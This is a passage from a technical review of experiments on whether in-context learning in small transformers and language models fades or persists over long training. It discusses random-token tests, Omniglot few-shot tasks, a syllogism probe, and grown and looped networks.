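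The Switch test works here too. Given "happy is dog" and the query "happy", a network that relies on position treats "happy" as the noun and outputs "dog happy happy", while one that relies on memory outputs "happy happy happy".

Success on random tokens peaked early and then fell to zero. But on the Switch test, the network still followed position some of the time, except when word frequencies were highly skewed. It usually relied on memory for common words and more on context for rare ones. In-context learning therefore partly remained for words from training after it had disappeared for random tokens.

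The circuit still worked on known words, so the random-token score must have fallen for some reason other than the circuit breaking down. Training had moved the embeddings of nouns and adjectives into separate clusters, far from where random vectors lie. The network stopped succeeding on random tokens at about the time that a classifier could first tell nouns from adjectives by their embeddings alone. The circuit had probably come to depend on features that random vectors lack. The network also has to output the random words, which may itself be difficult.

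Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps kept random-token accuracy close to perfect. This fits the explanation, because resets make random embeddings a normal part of training. If the resets went on for long enough, the ability could survive after they stopped. Stronger weight decay had little or no effect on the ability, even though L2 regularisation had preserved ICL on trained characters in the 2023 experiments.

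#### The few-shot task with trained embeddings

Anand and colleagues also repeated the few-shot task with 1,600 tokens instead of drawings, each with a trainable embedding. They tested a four-layer transformer with the labels 0 and 1, on both trained tokens and random vectors. The score on random vectors dropped abruptly, while the score on trained tokens stayed high. This happened at every level of burstiness and ambiguity they tried.

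These correspond to the held-out-class and neutral-label tests, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same network lost ICL. Published long runs on Omniglot do not include this comparison, and the result may not carry over to Omniglot because the encoder has learned to represent characters. Its embedding of a new drawing therefore has much more in common with the embeddings of familiar characters than a random vector does.

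Whether ICL survives on trained tokens may also depend on this version of the task. In 5 to 20% of cases, a token came with a randomly chosen label instead of its usual one. Memorization alone was then not enough to answer every query, so ICL stayed useful. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* reports a related effect on Omniglot, where networks trained on 200 classes acquired ICL only after the researchers reassigned the query's label in 20% of the sequences.

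#### Unfamiliar words in a syllogism

Anand and colleagues also tested checkpoints of a larger open language model, Pythia-1.4B, with the prompt "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". The score compares the model's probability for Z, the correct answer, with its probability for Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With a random vector in place of X, accuracy spiked early in training and then fell below 50%.

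A model that had simply lost the ability would guess and score about 50%. A lower score means the model favours Y, the word that follows "X are" in the first sentence, as an induction head would. The low score could therefore come from copying from the context, which is a kind of ICL but doesn't solve the syllogism.

GPT-2 large scored 2% with a random vector and 93.3% with ordinary letters. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, with about 10% of the tokens replaced by random vectors, it scored 92.7% with a random vector and 92.3% with letters. The model could already solve the syllogism before fine-tuning, so it probably only had to learn to handle an unfamiliar vector. Its initial 2% score did not mean that the underlying ability was gone.

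### Claims that ICL persists

A claim that ICL persists can be wrong for the same reasons as a claim that it has disappeared. It depends on which test the researchers used and how long they trained the model.

#### Identical drawings in the context and the query

The strongest evidence for lasting ICL comes from an experiment that changed the training data. Singh and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that ICL is at a disadvantage because it must match the query to a different drawing of the same character, whereas CIWL matches it to a label that never changes. They removed this disadvantage by putting the query's exact drawing in the context. Each class still had 20 drawings, so memorising was as hard as before.

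In the two-layer network, the swapped-label score then rose to 1 and stayed there. This is better evidence than a high neutral-label score because it shows that the network followed the context even when answering from memory would have given a different label, though it doesn't rule out a weaker memory.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12-layer networks and sequences of eight pairs, in which all three context drawings of the query's class were identical to the query. The swapped-label score again showed no sign of declining. But the comparison network, trained on different drawings, still had some ICL at the end of the run, so the evidence that ICL is permanent is weaker at this size. They also don't say whether the test sequences used identical drawings. If they did, the persistent ability might be limited to recognising exact copies.

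*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* independently made the same change and tested it on new characters. Exact copies made ICL stronger and more stable, and a single copy in the context was enough. On three datasets of more complex images, including CIFAR-100, ICL emerged only with exact copies. The paper argues that copies make the matching step trivial, which lets the network form previous-token heads early. That explains why ICL emerges more easily, and it would last because the copies also remove its handicap.

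In those runs, 10% of the training sequences lacked the query's class, so the networks also needed in-weights learning. The paper used only the held-out-class and absent-class tests. A swapped-label test would show whether exact copies keep ICL dominant even when training also rewards memorisation.

#### ICL that comes back

ICL faded and then returned in one of the two-layer networks with MLPs that Singh and colleagues trained in 2025. A score at chance near the end of a run may therefore be a temporary low point, and a high score may precede another decline. The scores can't show whether the circuit stayed intact through the low point and then drove the output again, or broke down and re-formed. Combining layers from before, during and after the low point, as in the main experiment, could show which happened.

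The 2023 L2 result is ambiguous for a different reason. The ICL score stayed level while the absent-class score fell. This suggests that the penalty favoured ICL over memory, but a shift from pure IWL to CIWL would also lower the absent-class score. Only a label-present test could show whether the penalty reduced memorising or just made it depend on the context.

#### Grown and looped networks

In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues reported that two kinds of network retain ICL better than an ordinary 12-layer transformer. A grown network starts with four layers and copies its middle four at steps 50,000 and 100,000, which brings it to eight and then 12 layers. The copies then train separately. A looped network has four layers and applies them three times in a row.

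Over 40 million steps on bursty sequences with fixed labels, the networks that copy or repeat early computations kept a higher score on new characters than the ordinary network and had a lower absent-class score. Kapl and colleagues suggest that this copying or repetition makes it harder for memory to displace ICL.

An ordinary four-layer network scored about the same as the grown one. The advantage over 12 layers may therefore come from starting shallow, with growth only preserving it. That would still be notable, since growth was complete after 0.25% of the run. This explanation also seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that depth had no consistent effect on how ICL fades, although that experiment used only two sets of starting weights.

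One network can end with a higher score than another without having retained more of its ICL. Suppose one network falls from 90% to 70% and another from 80% to 65%, where chance is 50%. The first goes from 40 points above chance to 20, and the second from 30 to 15. Both have lost half of their ICL, and the first ends higher only because it peaked higher. Comparing each network with its own peak would separate retention from initial strength.

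The two tests also leave open which strategy dominates. A high held-out-class score doesn't show that the network uses the context for characters it has memorised, and a low absent-class score is just what CIWL would produce. At least three kinds of network would score high on new characters and low on the absent-class test. Two further tests would tell them apart, here with eight pairs in the context and full scoring on the label-present test:

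| Network | Swapped-label | Label-present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICL with little memory | High | About 12.5% |
| ICL dominant, some CIWL | High | Above 12.5% |
| CIWL dominant, ICL still working | Low | High |

A high swapped-label score and a low label-present score would mean that the looped network had kept ICL and memorised little, as Kapl and colleagues propose. The reverse would mean that it had come to rely on memorisation, as the two-layer network of 2025 did, but still had its ICL circuit.

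They replaced the outputs of many induction heads with average values in language models with up to 3 billion parameters, and few-shot performance dropped more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. They report no such experiment on the Omniglot networks. Running it there when ICL peaks and again at the end of training would show whether the heads responsible for the early score still produce the later one.
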